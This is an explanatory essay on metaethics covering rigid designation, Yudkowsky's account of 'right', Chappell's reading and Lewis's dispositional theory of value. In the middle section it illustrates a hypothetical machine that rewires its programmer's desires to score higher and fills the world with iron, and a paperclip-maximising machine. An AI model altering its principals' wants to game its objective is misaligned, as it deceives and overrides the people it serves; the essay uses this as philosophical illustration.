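# Rigid designation in metaethics, and whether our descendants' values could be better than ours

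## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Moral values change over the centuries, and those of people a thousand years from now may differ from ours more than ours differ from those of the ancient Romans. If our descendants value some things we find pointless and others we find cruel, could they be right and we wrong, and by what measure? This question belongs to metaethics, the part of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. One answer applies rigid designation, an idea from the philosophy of language, to the word "right".

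A society in the year 3000 might consider friendship a waste of time and fill arenas to watch animals suffer. Its members might be intelligent, know more science than we do, and have heard our objections. They would be living well by their own values and badly by ours. We learn little from either judgment, because almost any way of life looks good by the values of the people who live it. The question is whether there is a standard that both they and we could be wrong about.

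### What metaethics asks

Whether it is wrong to put on the arena shows is a question in normative ethics, the study of what is good or bad and what we ought to do. A metaethicist asks what a person claims when she calls the shows wrong, whether any fact could make her claim true, and how anyone would find out. Metaethics stands to normative ethics roughly as the philosophy of science stands to science, according to the handbook chapter *Normative Ethics and Metaethics* (2015). Metaethicists step back from a moral dispute and examine what both sides take for granted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, they can mostly do this without taking a side, though it is doubtful that any theory of the nature of ethics is wholly free of moral assumptions. This doubt matters for a theory about what "right" names, because the theory could include an unnoticed judgment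 about what is right.

Plato's *Republic* has an early example of the difference. Thrasymachus holds that justice is whatever serves the stronger. Glaucon offers a kinder account, on which justice is an agreement people make because they would otherwise be at one another's mercy. Socrates thinks that justice is an independent and eternal standard for judging every human agreement. A follower of Glaucon and a follower of Socrates might agree about every debt and every punishment in Athens, but they would still disagree about justice in the year 3000, because an agreement can lapse by then and an eternal standard can't.

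Moral realists agree that moral claims report facts and that some of these claims are true (Sayre-McCord 2005, *Moral realism*). Some realists add that the facts do not depend on human thought and practice. This addition matters for the question about our descendants, so "moral realism" below means the stronger view that there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes.

Subjectivists hold that moral truth depends on an individual's attitudes. In the simplest version described in Jussi Suikkanen's *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism*, a person who says that eating meat is wrong is reporting that she disapproves of it. More careful versions appeal to the attitudes she would have if she were better informed and more coherent.

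Relativism, in the usual sense, is like subjectivism but with a group in place of the individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines it as the view that the truth or justification of a moral judgement is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group of people. On this view, "polygamy is morally wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Since the two views differ only in the number of people, "relativism" can cover both when that number doesn't affect the argument.

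A relativist's verdict depends on whose standards she uses. An agent relativist judges people by their own standards, so she must judge the arena shows permissible if the people of the year 3000 approve of them. An appraiser relativist uses the standards of whoever is judging, so she counts both our condemnation of the shows and the audience's praise as true.

Views of this family are attractive because they need no moral facts beyond people's attitudes, and they make it fairly easy to see how anyone could know right from wrong. But Suikkanen describes an objection to them, which is that they have a consequence many people find unacceptable. If calling female genital mutilation wrong just reports my disapproval of it, then the practice would stop being wrong, for me, as soon as I came to approve of it. Worse, a society that slid into cruelty over a thousand years would thereby have made cruelty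 right for itself. Rigid designation is supposed to let a theory avoid this consequence while keeping some link between morality and what human beings care about.

### Rigid and non-rigid designators

"The 43rd President of the United States" and "George W. Bush" pick out the same man. If the 2000 election had gone the other way, the 43rd President would have been Al Gore, but "George W. Bush" would still pick out Bush, the man who lost. In *Naming and Necessity*, the text of his 1970 Princeton lectures, the philosopher Saul Kripke calls an expression a rigid designator if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation we use it to talk about. So the name "George W. Bush" is rigid, and the description "the 43rd President" is not. Kripke's own example was Richard Nixon. Someone else, such as Hubert Humphrey, might have been President in 1970, but no one else might have been Nixon.

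A "possible world" is just a possible situation. When we say "suppose Nixon had lost", we have already settled whom we are talking about, and we ask what would have happened to him. Kripke complains that philosophers instead treat a possible world like a foreign country seen through a telescope, where they must look for somebody who resembles Nixon closely enough to count as him.

There is a tempting mistake about how other people use words. Nixon's parents might have called him something else, and another couple might have called their son Richard Nixon. Neither possibility bears on whether the name, as we use it, is rigid. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* puts the point, a rigid designator has a certain use in the actual world, and given that use it picks out the same object in every possible world, whatever the inhabitants of those worlds do with the word.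 We describe their situation in our language. So if the people of the year 3000 apply the sound "right" to whatever fills an arena, that is a fact about their vocabulary. It does not change what we ask when we ask whether the shows are right. (Whether their word would then mean the same as ours is a further matter, and a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth presses on exactly that point.)

Kripke defined rigidity across possible worlds, or ways things might have been, while the question about our descendants concerns how things will be. The idea seems to extend to times as well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" picks out Venus on most evenings and a comet on an evening when a comet outshines it, whereas "Hesperus", an old name for Venus, picks out Venus on every date. But a word can be rigid across possible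 worlds and not across times, or the reverse, and some philosophers urge caution about the analogy between the two. Anyone who thinks that "right" names one standard for all people at all times needs the word to be rigid across both.

### What fixes a word's reference

People used the word "water" for thousands of years before chemists discovered that water is H2O. They recognised it by its look, its feel and perhaps its taste. In the third lecture of *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke asks what we would say about a liquid that looked and felt like water but had a completely different atomic structure. He thinks we would call it "fool's water", as we call iron pyrites "fool's gold", and that we would say the same about such a liquid in an imagined situation. If he is right, the word "water" referred to H2O even before anyone knew what water was made of.

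Speakers can even be wrong about the features they use to recognise a thing. Kripke imagines that an atmospheric illusion around the gold mines made gold look yellow when it was really blue. Newspapers would then report that gold had turned out to be blue, not that there was no gold. If "right" works similarly, people's current moral judgements could be badly mistaken about what the word names.

The water case also bears on an old argument in metaethics. At the beginning of the twentieth century, G. E. Moore argued against theories that identify goodness with some natural property, such as being pleasant. He observed that a person who understands both words can grant that a thing is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. He concluded that goodness and pleasantness are different properties, and that the same argument would refute every such theory. The reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia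 of Philosophy gives it, is that a person can also sensibly wonder whether water is H2O, even though being water just is being H2O. So two thoughts can differ even when they are about the same property. This reply removes an obstacle to such theories, but it does not establish which property, if any, goodness is, or explain why moral thinking seems so unlike thinking about liquids.

Kripke explains how a word can name a thing whose nature nobody yet knows by distinguishing between fixing a word's reference and giving its meaning. Fixing the reference settles which thing the word names. In his example, someone declares that one metre is to be the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain moment. This settles which length "one metre" names, but it does not make "one metre" short for "the length of that stick", because the same person can truly say that if the stick had been heated beforehand,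 it would have been longer than a metre at that moment. "One metre" is therefore rigid, unlike "the length of the stick at that moment", and a table one metre long would still have been one metre long whatever had happened to the stick.

The stick used to define the metre could have been a different length when the metre was defined, and if it expands the following summer, the metre does not expand with it. Human values might similarly set a standard that later human values fail to meet. But the person who defined the metre knows without measuring that the stick was a metre long at the chosen moment. If our current opinions fixed what "right" refers to in the same way, we would know without any moral thought that those opinions are right, which is absurd. A defender of this approach does better to appeal to idealised values, meaning what people would value after learning the relevant facts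 and hearing the arguments that would move them, because we can be wrong about those today.

Light is a closer model for morality than the metre, because we pick out light by a response in ourselves. We call it light because it lets us see, but it doesn't follow that letting us see is what makes it light. Kripke imagines a world in which all humans are blind, and says that there would still be light in it. He also imagines creatures who get visual impressions like ours from sound waves. Sound would not be light in their world. The creatures would be sensitive to sound the way we are sensitive to light.

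Suppose that "right" came to name such things as relieving suffering and being loyal to friends because people value them. Then "We call it right because we value it" would be true as an account of how the word got its reference. "It is right because we value it" is a much stronger claim, since it implies that relieving suffering would stop being right if we stopped caring about it. On the rigid reading, that implication is false, just as it is false that light would cease to exist if we all went blind. The audience in the arena resembles Kripke's second set of creatures more than the blind, because its members may feel the same warm approval that we feel at an act of kindness, but in response to something else.

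It is an open question how far the comparison holds. Physicists found a single cause of our visual impressions, but it is much less clear that human values, even idealised ones, all respond to one thing. Kripke admits that using a word of this sort involves an assumption that could be false. We suppose that tigers form a single kind, for example, but if the animals turn out to have nothing to do with one another, then there are really two kinds of tigers. In a footnote he also considers people who think that there might have been another form of heat besides the motion of molecules. He is disinclined to agree, but says that they can read "our heat" for "heat" in his examples and lose little. That substitution may well be harmless for heat, but few people would be content to hear that the arena shows are merely wrong by "our right".

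The view is that "right" names one fixed standard, the one our own values track, no matter whom we judge or when they live. Our descendants' values are therefore better than ours only if they do better by that standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended an informal version, and academic philosophers have developed a related, more technical view. Critics object that this approach is parochial, because it judges everyone by a standard that depends on the accident of who we are. They also say that it is relativism under another name, because people with other values could fix their own "right" in the same way, and that it makes moral progress impossible, because a standard drawn from our own values seems to leave no room to improve on them.

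## "Right" as the name of one fixed standard: Yudkowsky's account

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, set out his account of "right" in a series of blog posts in the summer of 2008. He wanted an account because he hoped to build a machine that would do what is right, and a programmer can't give a machine that goal without knowing what the word stands for. The central post is *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He explained the account differently in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) because a professional philosopher had summarized the first post in a way he thought was wrong.

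### What "right" stands for

Yudkowsky observes that rightness passes backward from a result to whatever brings it about. Suppose a train is bearing down on a child and a switch would stop it. If flipping the switch is right, so is pulling a string attached to the switch, and so is pressing a button that moves the string. Even people who think of morality as a set of duties accept this, since anyone with a duty to save the child has a duty to press the button. Yudkowsky adds that he never thought to doubt this pattern, even in the years when he believed he knew nothing about morality.

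But the pattern only moves rightness from one thing to another, and doesn't explain where rightness comes from in the first place. If we keep asking why, we get from the button to the string, from the string to the switch, and finally to the child's life. We could add that the child may grow up to be a useful trading partner, but then we can ask why trade matters. If we appeal to a general rule, such as that it is better for any child to live than to die, we can ask why that rule holds.

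Yudkowsky replaces the word "right" with what it stands for. He first asks us to imagine people whose brains register, for any group of objects, the remainder after division by five, although they have never learned to count. Seventeen stones and two stones would look alike to them in this respect. They would be wrong to think the remainder was an extra ingredient in the stones, like an electric charge. But it would still be true that the seventeen stones have remainder two and false that they have remainder three. Judgements about a property can be true or false as long as there is a stable way to compute it, even if the people computing it can't explain how they do it.

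He thinks rightness is a property of this sort, with a much larger computation behind it. The computation covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether anyone has suffered an injustice, and many other concerns. He doesn't think any one of these is the real criterion from which the rest follow. For any item, we can imagine another that outweighs it. For example, he would not think it right to pull the child from the tracks if everyone on Earth would lose the ability to love as a result. He says the whole is just the sum of its parts, and that it is a mistake to infer from such cases that a single perfect criterion lies behind the list.

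The list includes not only what people value now but also the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, so our present values only approximate the standard. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later restatement of the theory on a reference site, gives two examples. One person wants revenge on the Capulets, but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Another campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does it out of kindness, but would stop if he could see how much bitterness towards people who wear them was driving him. Their current opinions are wrong by their own idealised values. Yudkowsky says all this holds only as far as such an extrapolation is coherent, and he doesn't promise that the arguments all lead to one set of values.

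The computation includes what counts as a good argument. A man might say that interracial marriage disgusts him, and that this disgust is his moral intuition. Yudkowsky replies that there is no general rule to obey one's intuitions. The man has mentioned an intuition, whereas people who argue about morality use theirs, for example when they point out that such a marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent. Although the theory draws its standard from human values, it does not give a feeling authority just because somebody has it. We can examine the feeling and reject it on the basis of everything else we care about.

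Nobody can write the computation down, because it is too large and people cannot inspect it in themselves. An early commenter on *The Meaning of Right* complained that the account leaves out the most important part, which is how we find out which values are on the list and what happens if we disagree. On the first point, Yudkowsky says we find out by ordinary moral argument, and he offers no procedure to replace it. We already have some moral knowledge to start from. A sceptic who claims to know nothing about morality would have no grounds for rejecting the rule "do whatever Emperor Ming says", Ming being a tyrant from science fiction. If she does reject it, she knows something about what "right" stands for.

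### A function with one place, and the pill

Yudkowsky explains the next step with the word "sexy". We can treat it as a two-place function, which takes an admirer and the person admired, so that the answer depends on the admirer. We can also treat it as a one-place function, which stands for one particular sense of attractiveness and takes only the person admired. Similarly, "taller than" has two places, but "taller than Napoleon" has one, and whether someone is taller than Napoleon doesn't depend on who measures them.

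In the moral case, the two-place function *R*(judge, situation) looks up the judge's values and applies them to the situation. The one-place function *r*(situation) directly evaluates the questions on the list, such as whether anyone died and whether people are happy. Yudkowsky holds that "right", as he uses it, is *r*.

Suppose somebody slips me a pill that makes me want to kill people. If "right" were the two-place function, with the agent as the judge, then *R*(me before the pill, killing) would be wrong and *R*(me after the pill, killing) would be right, so the pill would have made murder permissible for me. With the one-place function, killing is wrong both before and after, because the state of my brain is not an input to the function. If I did kill people after taking the pill, Yudkowsky says, something other than morality would be controlling my actions.

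Arbital turns the case into a decision about whether to take a pill that will make you think it right to murder twelve-year-olds in secret. It would be terrible reasoning to conclude that the pill is harmless because the murders you will commit will be all right by then. Any theory of what "right" means has to explain what is wrong with this reasoning, and the one-place function explains it easily.

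The case does not refute every two-place theory. An appraiser relativist, who judges everyone by the standards of the person judging, can also condemn the murders, because the person now judging hasn't taken the pill. But she can't say that her verdict would still be correct if she herself changed. Yudkowsky can say this of his verdict, and he would say the same about the arena audience in the year 3000. A thousand years of history might gradually change a whole population's values in the way the pill changes one man's overnight. But history also brings new facts and good arguments, and some changes in values might be better because they come from these.

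### Ord's summary and the machine that does what I want

In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky used an example from machine design to explain why he rejected a short summary of his theory by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Ord had suggested that "I should do X" means that I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed. This was a natural reading, because Yudkowsky had just said that rightness includes the arguments that would sway us, and a fully informed person would have heard them.

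A programmer builds a powerful machine and tries to give it the principle "Do what I want". The machine scores possible outcomes and chooses the action with the highest expected score. X is something the programmer weakly desires at the start, and Y is something else. The machine scores four outcomes as follows.

| What the programmer desires | What exists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 units of X | +20 |
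| Y, strongly | 20 units of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 units of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 units of Y | +60 |

These scores seem to match the instruction, but they can reward the machine for changing what the programmer wants. The machine scores nothing for producing things he does not want, and more for satisfying a strong desire than a weak one. Suppose that X is hard to obtain. The machine scores 20 if it works hard and leaves the programmer's mind alone, but 60 if it makes him strongly desire Y and then produces Y. It can choose as Y whatever is easiest to make in bulk, and Yudkowsky suggests iron atoms, because they are very stable. So the machine rewires the programmer to want iron and fills the world with it.

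Yudkowsky considers some repairs and thinks they all fail. If the designers put a ceiling on the score, or have the machine ignore how strongly the programmer desires things, the machine still has a reason to make him desire something it can be nearly certain of getting. If they forbid it to change him at all, it can't talk to him, since talking to people changes them. If they forbid particular methods of changing him, it has a reason to look for others.

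He thinks the principle is wrong. We don't judge a future to be good just because the people in it have what they want. If we did, we would be glad to have someone alter us so that we strongly wanted something easy to get. This is also a problem for Ord's summary. What I would attempt if I were fully informed depends on what I would want, and a pill or a machine could change that without hiding any facts from me. Ord's formula would imply that a fully informed lover of iron should make iron, because that is what he would attempt.

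The word "attempt" raises a further problem. Another early reader of *The Meaning of Right* asked whether the arguments on the list are those that would sway us to act or only those that would get us to agree that an act is moral. If they only get us to agree, the reader said, we still need to know what we are agreeing to. People sometimes conclude that they ought to do something and then fail to do it, so an argument could be on the list under the second reading but not the first.

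Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first is meant to compute the answer to "What is 2 + 3?" The second is meant to compute the answer to "What does this calculator output when someone presses 2, + and 3?" The first is correct only if it displays 5, so a fault in its circuits could make it wrong. The second would be correct even with a fault, because whatever it displays is the answer to its question.

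He thinks we resemble the first calculator and the machine in the example resembles the second. When we wonder what to do, we are asking how to keep our friends and our people from harm, how everyone can have more fun, how we can get more control over our lives, and perhaps a thousand other things. We are not trying to predict our own decision, because then any decision would be right as soon as we made it. We may not be able to spell out what we are asking, just as a calculator can't print a diagram of its own circuits, but the question is fixed. Moral arguments may change what we value, and even what we accept as a moral argument, but all of these changes grow from one starting point, which stays fixed.

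In the discussion that followed, Ord asked how each person's question is generated. Yudkowsky replied that this could mean several things. Evolved psychology and cultural history cause the question, and a machine would find out what it is by examining the person's brain. But to justify an answer, we have to appeal to the question itself, meaning survival, happiness and the rest. The history explains how humans came to ask about such things, but it doesn't supply a reason to save the child.

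Ord's summary is closer to Yudkowsky's theory than this exchange suggests. We could amend it to say that I should do what I would want, given the values I actually have, after learning the facts and hearing the arguments. When we then imagine that I take the pill, we still judge by the values I have without it, so killing remains wrong. Arbital describes the theory in almost these terms. Yudkowsky had to reject only what Ord's version implies about imagined situations, since the two versions would recommend much the same acts today.

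### The Pebblesorters

Yudkowsky's fable *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008) is about the Pebblesorters, a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. They eat and mate in order to sort pebbles. They can't say what makes a heap correct, and their early heaps were mostly small, with 23 or 29 pebbles, for example. Three thousand years ago a leader called Biko built a heap of 91 and proclaimed it correct, and his followers built many more. Over the following centuries the best-educated Pebblesorters began to feel that 91 was incorrect, and they scattered those heaps with some regret, because a few were great works of art. Much later two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957 pebbles. The war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

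The reader can see what the Pebblesorters can't. A heap is correct if it contains a prime number of pebbles, that is, a number above one that only itself and one divide evenly. Ninety-one is 7 × 13, and 1957 is 19 × 103, so the philosopher had exhibited the factors. The Pebblesorters' word "correct" had a fixed reference all along, though none of them could have defined it. Biko was wrong by the very standard he was trying to apply, and no amount of admiration from his followers could have made 91 prime. The side-by-side heaps are also a good model of the arguments that Yudkowsky includes in "right". They changed people's minds, and they changed them for a reason that had to do with primes. (Some cynical Pebblesorters reply that opinions about heaps have only wandered at random, and human moral progress faces the same challenge.)

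Most Pebblesorters are also sure that any sufficiently intelligent machine would immediately see which heaps are correct. Their experience seems to support this, because their nearest evolutionary relatives make only heaps of two or three, and occasionally an incorrect heap of nine, while fish make no heaps at all. From outside, their confidence looks silly, because a machine could know a great deal about prime numbers and have no interest in piling up pebbles.

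Arbital makes the corresponding point about human morality with an imagined machine that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine could follow all our moral arguments and go on making paperclips, without any error of fact or logic. It doesn't disagree with us about what is right, since it isn't trying to do what is right. Philosophers call this kind of view externalism, because it allows someone to recognise a moral truth without being moved by it. The view conflicts with many people's sense that a sound moral argument should be able to persuade anyone who thinks clearly. Yudkowsky rejects that idea, though he hopes it holds among human beings. So on his account, even if the people who fill the arena in the year 3000 were clever, that would not show that they were right to fill it.

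Yudkowsky refuses to call saving the child "h-right", short for human-right. That label belongs to the view that each species has its own kind of rightness, on which a heap of 13 would be "p-right". The view can seem to follow if the Pebblesorters do not disagree with us. In *No License To Be Human*, another of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky says that his moral framework is a human one, but that he does not think acting in a human way licenses anything.

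The prefix is misleading in two ways. It makes rightness look like a two-place function, with a human variety and a Pebblesorter variety. But we already have a word for what the Pebblesorters pursue, "prime", and being prime isn't a way of being right. The prefix also suggests that acts are right because humans favour them, but human favour isn't on the list of concerns. If everyone on Earth took the pill, all humanity would approve of murder, and it would still be wrong. Yudkowsky writes in *The Meaning of Right* that there is no general moral principle that you should do what evolution programmed you to do.

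This position is consistent, though it may not satisfy someone who wants to compare the two species from outside. She needs a way to say that humans are guided by one standard and Pebblesorters by another, and the prefixes are useful for that. We can still make the comparison if we drop them, as Yudkowsky does.

### Moore's open question

Moore's open-question argument seems to apply especially well to a theory like this one, because a person can accept that the big computation ranks happiness above misery and still ask whether happiness is good.

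Yudkowsky answers by replacing "good" with what it stands for. Asking why it is good to be happy then means asking why happiness matches a list that includes happiness. He compares this to asking why 4 = 4, rather than why 2 + 2 = 4. The same happens if we ask why the whole computation is right. He says that "that big function" and "right" both refer to one computation that nobody can put into words, and that if we could write out both sides in full, we would get A = A.

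The question can feel open even if its answer is trivial, because no one can write out the two sides of the identity to see that they match. Arbital emphasizes that the identity was never supposed to be obvious, and that seeing it may take long thought and many arguments. This is in effect the earlier reply about water, except that we discover this identity by reflecting on our own judgements rather than in a laboratory. The identity can be both trivial and hard to see, just as two long arithmetic expressions can equal the same number but take a long time to check.

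The first answer depends on an assumption that Moore's defenders have no reason to grant. Yudkowsky tells his readers that he is talking about the function that labels things right in *their* brains. One reader objected that another person's "right" refers to that person's own function, which may or may not be the same. Yudkowsky expects a good deal of overlap, because neurologically normal humans share an evolved psychology. If he is wrong about some pair of people, the equation for them is A = B.

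### Is this rigid designation?

Arbital classes the theory as cognitivist, since moral claims can be true or false, and as naturalist, since their truth requires nothing beyond the ordinary world and logic. It also classes the theory as moral realism, but only in the sense that there is a fact of the matter about how right something is. This is weaker than the claim that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Whether Yudkowsky's theory meets that stronger standard depends on the role attitudes play in it. The academic philosopher Richard Chappell proposed an answer.

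Chappell separates two claims. The first is that "right" means, roughly, promoting certain goods, such as happiness and survival. The second is that the word has this meaning because the speaker desires those goods, or would desire them after suitable idealisation. Desire therefore fixes what the word refers to without being part of its content, so the content isn't subjective. Our eyesight similarly helps to fix what "light" refers to without being part of what light is.

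This reading accounts for most of what Yudkowsky says. After taking the pill I would desire other things, but when I describe that situation now, "right" keeps its present reference, so killing is still wrong there. Giving people new desires doesn't make the iron-making machine's actions right, because rightness doesn't consist in satisfying whatever desires people have.

The reading also has an implication that the pill case tends to hide. If I had always had a killer's fundamental values, I would have attached "right" to other goods and would be speaking a slightly different language. "Murder is right" would be true in that language, and someone who told me in ordinary English that murder is wrong would not be contradicting me. Chappell interprets the theory this way but does not accept it. He counts this implication heavily against it, because he thinks that people with different fundamental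 values can share the concept of what is right and still disagree about what falls under it. Much of the charge of relativism comes from this implication.

The later restatement on Arbital supports Chappell. On this account, what is right is a fixed logical object for each person at a given moment: the result of extrapolating the mind that person actually has. It stays the same even if we imagine that person with a different mind. In Kripke's terms, the actual mind fixes the word's reference, and the word is then rigid.

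Yudkowsky, however, has said he doesn't see his view that way. In a 2012 essay he imagines three people who find a pie that belongs to nobody. One wants all of it, the second thinks an equal split is fair, and the third thinks fairness means giving equal weight to everyone's idea of what is fair. Yudkowsky sides with the second. He argues that if "fair" meant only what everyone thinks is fair, the definition would be circular and there would be nothing for anyone to have a view about.

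Yudkowsky reports that several philosophers have compared this stance to rigid designation, and he resists the comparison. A person who hears the sound "numbers" and thinks of Euclidean geometry has attached the sound to something else, but she hasn't said anything false. Yudkowsky says that he cares about fairness itself and not the word "fair", so talk of designation only adds a layer between him and his subject. He adds that his picture of the world has room for physics and logic, and that designation would have to reduce to those before it interested him much.

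Philosophically trained readers replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood rigidity as a claim about how other people use a word, a mistake that is also easy to make about Nixon's name. The woman who uses "numbers" to mean geometry is therefore not a counterexample, because her word is also rigid if it still refers to geometry when she describes imagined situations.

One reply contrasted "is fair" with "has my favourite property". The first attributes the same property in every situation we describe, while the second attributes whichever property I like best in that situation. This is almost the same as the contrast between *r* and *R*. So Yudkowsky's "right" is a rigid designator in the standard sense, whether or not he finds the label useful.

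Chappell explained that he had introduced the idea only to let desires settle what moral words pick out without making morality *about* desires. Yudkowsky said this sounded good and asked whether it could be said without the notion of reference. He preferred to explain how moral ideas came to have the power to move us, rather than how they came to pick out certain properties. By this point, little disagreement remained about what Yudkowsky's theory implies.

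The label still matters, because the two stories leave different things unexplained. Suppose a calculator displays 6 when someone presses 2, + and 3. It may be adding badly, or it may be correctly computing another function that gives 6 for 2 and 3. Both functions exist in logic, and we can't tell by studying arithmetic which one the calculator is computing. We need an account of what makes it an adding machine. In the same way, when someone in the year 3000 calls the arena shows right, she may be mistaken about the standard we call "right", or she may be saying something true about another one. Yudkowsky can't tell these cases apart just by saying that he is interested in the logical entity and not the word. He needs an account of how a speaker's word gets attached to one entity rather than another, which is the extra layer he hoped to do without. His remarks about idealised values look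 like the beginnings of such an account.

The label can also make the theory seem more authoritative than it is. One reader suspected that treating "right" as a rigid designator was a kind of trick, perhaps unintended, that kept the word sounding absolute in a theory that no longer supported this. The suspicion has some merit, because a word can easily be rigid. The Pebblesorters' "correct" is rigid if they use it for the same property in every situation, and so is the killer's "right". A rigid word still refers to the same standard when people's values change, but that gives people who didn't already care about the standard no reason to start.

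Yudkowsky doesn't claim otherwise, and he doubts that any theory could do better. In *The Meaning of Right* he imagines a great light in the sky that tells us happiness is bad, pain is better, and we should kill babies. We would still have to decide whether to obey it.

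## The academic version: value as what we are actually disposed to value

On Chappell's reading of Yudkowsky, our desires determine which things "right" refers to, but they are not part of what makes those things right. Academic philosophers were already working on a similar idea in the 1980s. Some of them wrote about value in general rather than rightness, and they stated the idea precisely enough that we can apply it to specific cases.

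A response-dependent account is a theory on which being right or valuable consists in being such as to draw a certain response from certain people under certain conditions. Sweetness is a common comparison. Sugar is sweet because of how it tastes to people whose tongues are working normally, and someone with a bad cold can be wrong about what is sweet. Peter Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives the moral version in roughly this form:

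An act is wrong if and only if any being of sort B who considered it under conditions C would disapprove of it.

Vallentyne sees why people like such accounts. They ground morality in the attitudes of beings with minds, so they don't need mysterious prescriptive properties. They also allow that a whole society can be wrong about morality, because it may fail to meet conditions C.

But the blanks can't be filled in with a description that guarantees the right answer. Suppose we define a perfect squareness detector as a being that sees all and only square things as square. Then a thing is square if and only if such a being would see it as square, but squareness doesn't depend on anyone's seeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* rules out this trick by requiring that the conditions not amount to whatever it takes to get the answer right. The same trick in ethics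 would be to ask what a person with perfect moral judgement would disapprove of.

### Lewis's definition

The most discussed version is David Lewis's, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted 1999). He says that, among things of the right category, the values are exactly those that we would be disposed to value if conditions were ideal. He adds that this raises five questions: what attitude valuing is, what category of things it applies to, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and what modal status the equivalence has (for instance, whether it holds in every possible situation or only in the actual one).

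Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, defends a theory based on Lewis's and illustrates this account of valuing with his own smoking. He often wanted to smoke but also wanted to be rid of that desire, so he desired cigarettes without valuing them. In an ordinary conflict of desires, as when he wanted both to see a film and to stay in his office to finish a paper, he did not want to lose either desire.

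The ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. To find out whether solitude is a value, I would imagine a solitary life as vividly and completely as I could, and notice whether I wanted to want it. Some critics would add that I must also know all the relevant facts. López de Sa tends to agree with Lewis that this knowledge helps us weigh values against each other but does not settle what the values are. Lewis's ideal conditions are therefore less demanding than Yudkowsky's, which include every argument that would move us.

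López de Sa reads "we" as the people disposed to value as the speaker does on the matter at hand, however many there are. Lewis calls the equivalence "equivocally analytical". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he means that it is true by definition on some ways of making our ordinary words precise.

Lewis presented the theory at a symposium, published as Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). In the first of its three papers, Michael Smith explains why anyone would want such a theory. He sets out three claims that are each plausible but seem incompatible: moral judgements express beliefs; a person who judges an act right thereby has some motive to do it; and motives consist partly of desires, which are separate from beliefs. Smith thinks a dispositional theory can reconcile the three, because it holds that the belief a moral judgement expresses is about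 what we would favour.

Lewis likewise claims a conceptual connection between value and motivation, though he hedges it heavily. If something is a value, a person in ideal conditions will value it. If she also desires what she desires to desire, she will desire it, and if no other desire outweighs this one, she will pursue it.

### If we had valued cruelty

Lewis raises the main difficulty himself, in a passage that Koons quotes in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* (2003). If human psychology had been different, we might have been disposed, even under ideal conditions, to value "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else". Lewis says it seems wrong that these would then have been values. Vallentyne gives a more serious example, in which different laws of nature, a mutation or something in the atmosphere has led people to approve of torture for fun. If wrongness depends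 on how the people around at the time would respond, torture for fun is permissible in that situation.

For some words, this kind of result is acceptable. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts*, a paper on how moral truth depends on emotion, contrasts two sentences. Most people accept "If our taste were different, brownies would not be sweet," but reject the parallel claim that torture for fun might be acceptable if we had very different moral feelings.

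The paper also cites research with children, as reported by the philosopher Neil Levy. Children tended to say that a boy could wear a dress to school if the teacher permitted it, even when they had first called it wrong, but that hitting another child stayed wrong even with the teacher's permission. This is only indirect evidence about the torture sentence, since a teacher's permission is a much smaller change than a shift in everyone's feelings.

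López de Sa thinks "good" works like "funny". Following another philosopher, he says that *The Simpsons* would stop being funny if our sense of humour changed enough. He then considers a lie someone told him, and supposes that he is disposed to value it. If he had been stricter about lying, he thinks, the lie would not have been good. He admits that people quite often say they don't share this intuition, and that nothing he offers can refute them. The intuition is probably easier to accept about a single lie between acquaintances than it would be about torture.

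A defender of the simple theory might hope that ideal conditions will solve the problem. Perhaps nobody who was fully informed, fully rational and benevolent would approve of torture. Vallentyne grants that such requirements reduce the problem, but as long as the verdict still depends partly on the dispositions people happen to have, it can still vary with them. And "benevolent" is close to the squareness trick. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* lists more neutral conditions, such as full information, careful reflection and freedom from psychiatric disorder. The paper concludes that these probably can't exclude every approving torturer unless we write moral standards into them by hand. (The philosopher David Enoch has a more basic complaint, which is that it is unclear why ideal conditions should matter at all.)

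### Adding "actually"

The standard repair adds one word. Lewis considers it, and David Wiggins had proposed something similar in 1987. If we leave the ideal conditions unstated to keep the formulas short, the two versions are:

Plain: *x* is wrong in world *w* if and only if people in *w* would disapprove of it.

Rigidified: *x* is wrong in world *w* if and only if people in the actual world would disapprove of it.

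Suppose that in a possible world G, a gas in the atmosphere has altered human temperament, so that even after imagining every detail, people there approve of filling arenas to watch animals suffer. Under the plain formula, whether such a show in G is wrong depends on what the people of G would think of it. They would approve, so it is not wrong. Under the rigidified formula, it depends on what people in the actual world would think of the same show in G. We would disapprove, so it is wrong, even though nobody in G would ever think so.

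As in Yudkowsky's pill case, the people doing the act no longer supply the standard for judging it. Vallentyne can therefore call people like those in G morally depraved, which the plain formula doesn't allow.

However, "actually" picks out only a world, not a time. If the gas reached our own atmosphere in the year 2900, the audience in the year 3000 would be actual people too, and the formula's result would be unclear until we said which actual people count. Vallentyne avoids this gap by defining a rigid account as one that uses the same dispositions for every act, whatever its world or time.

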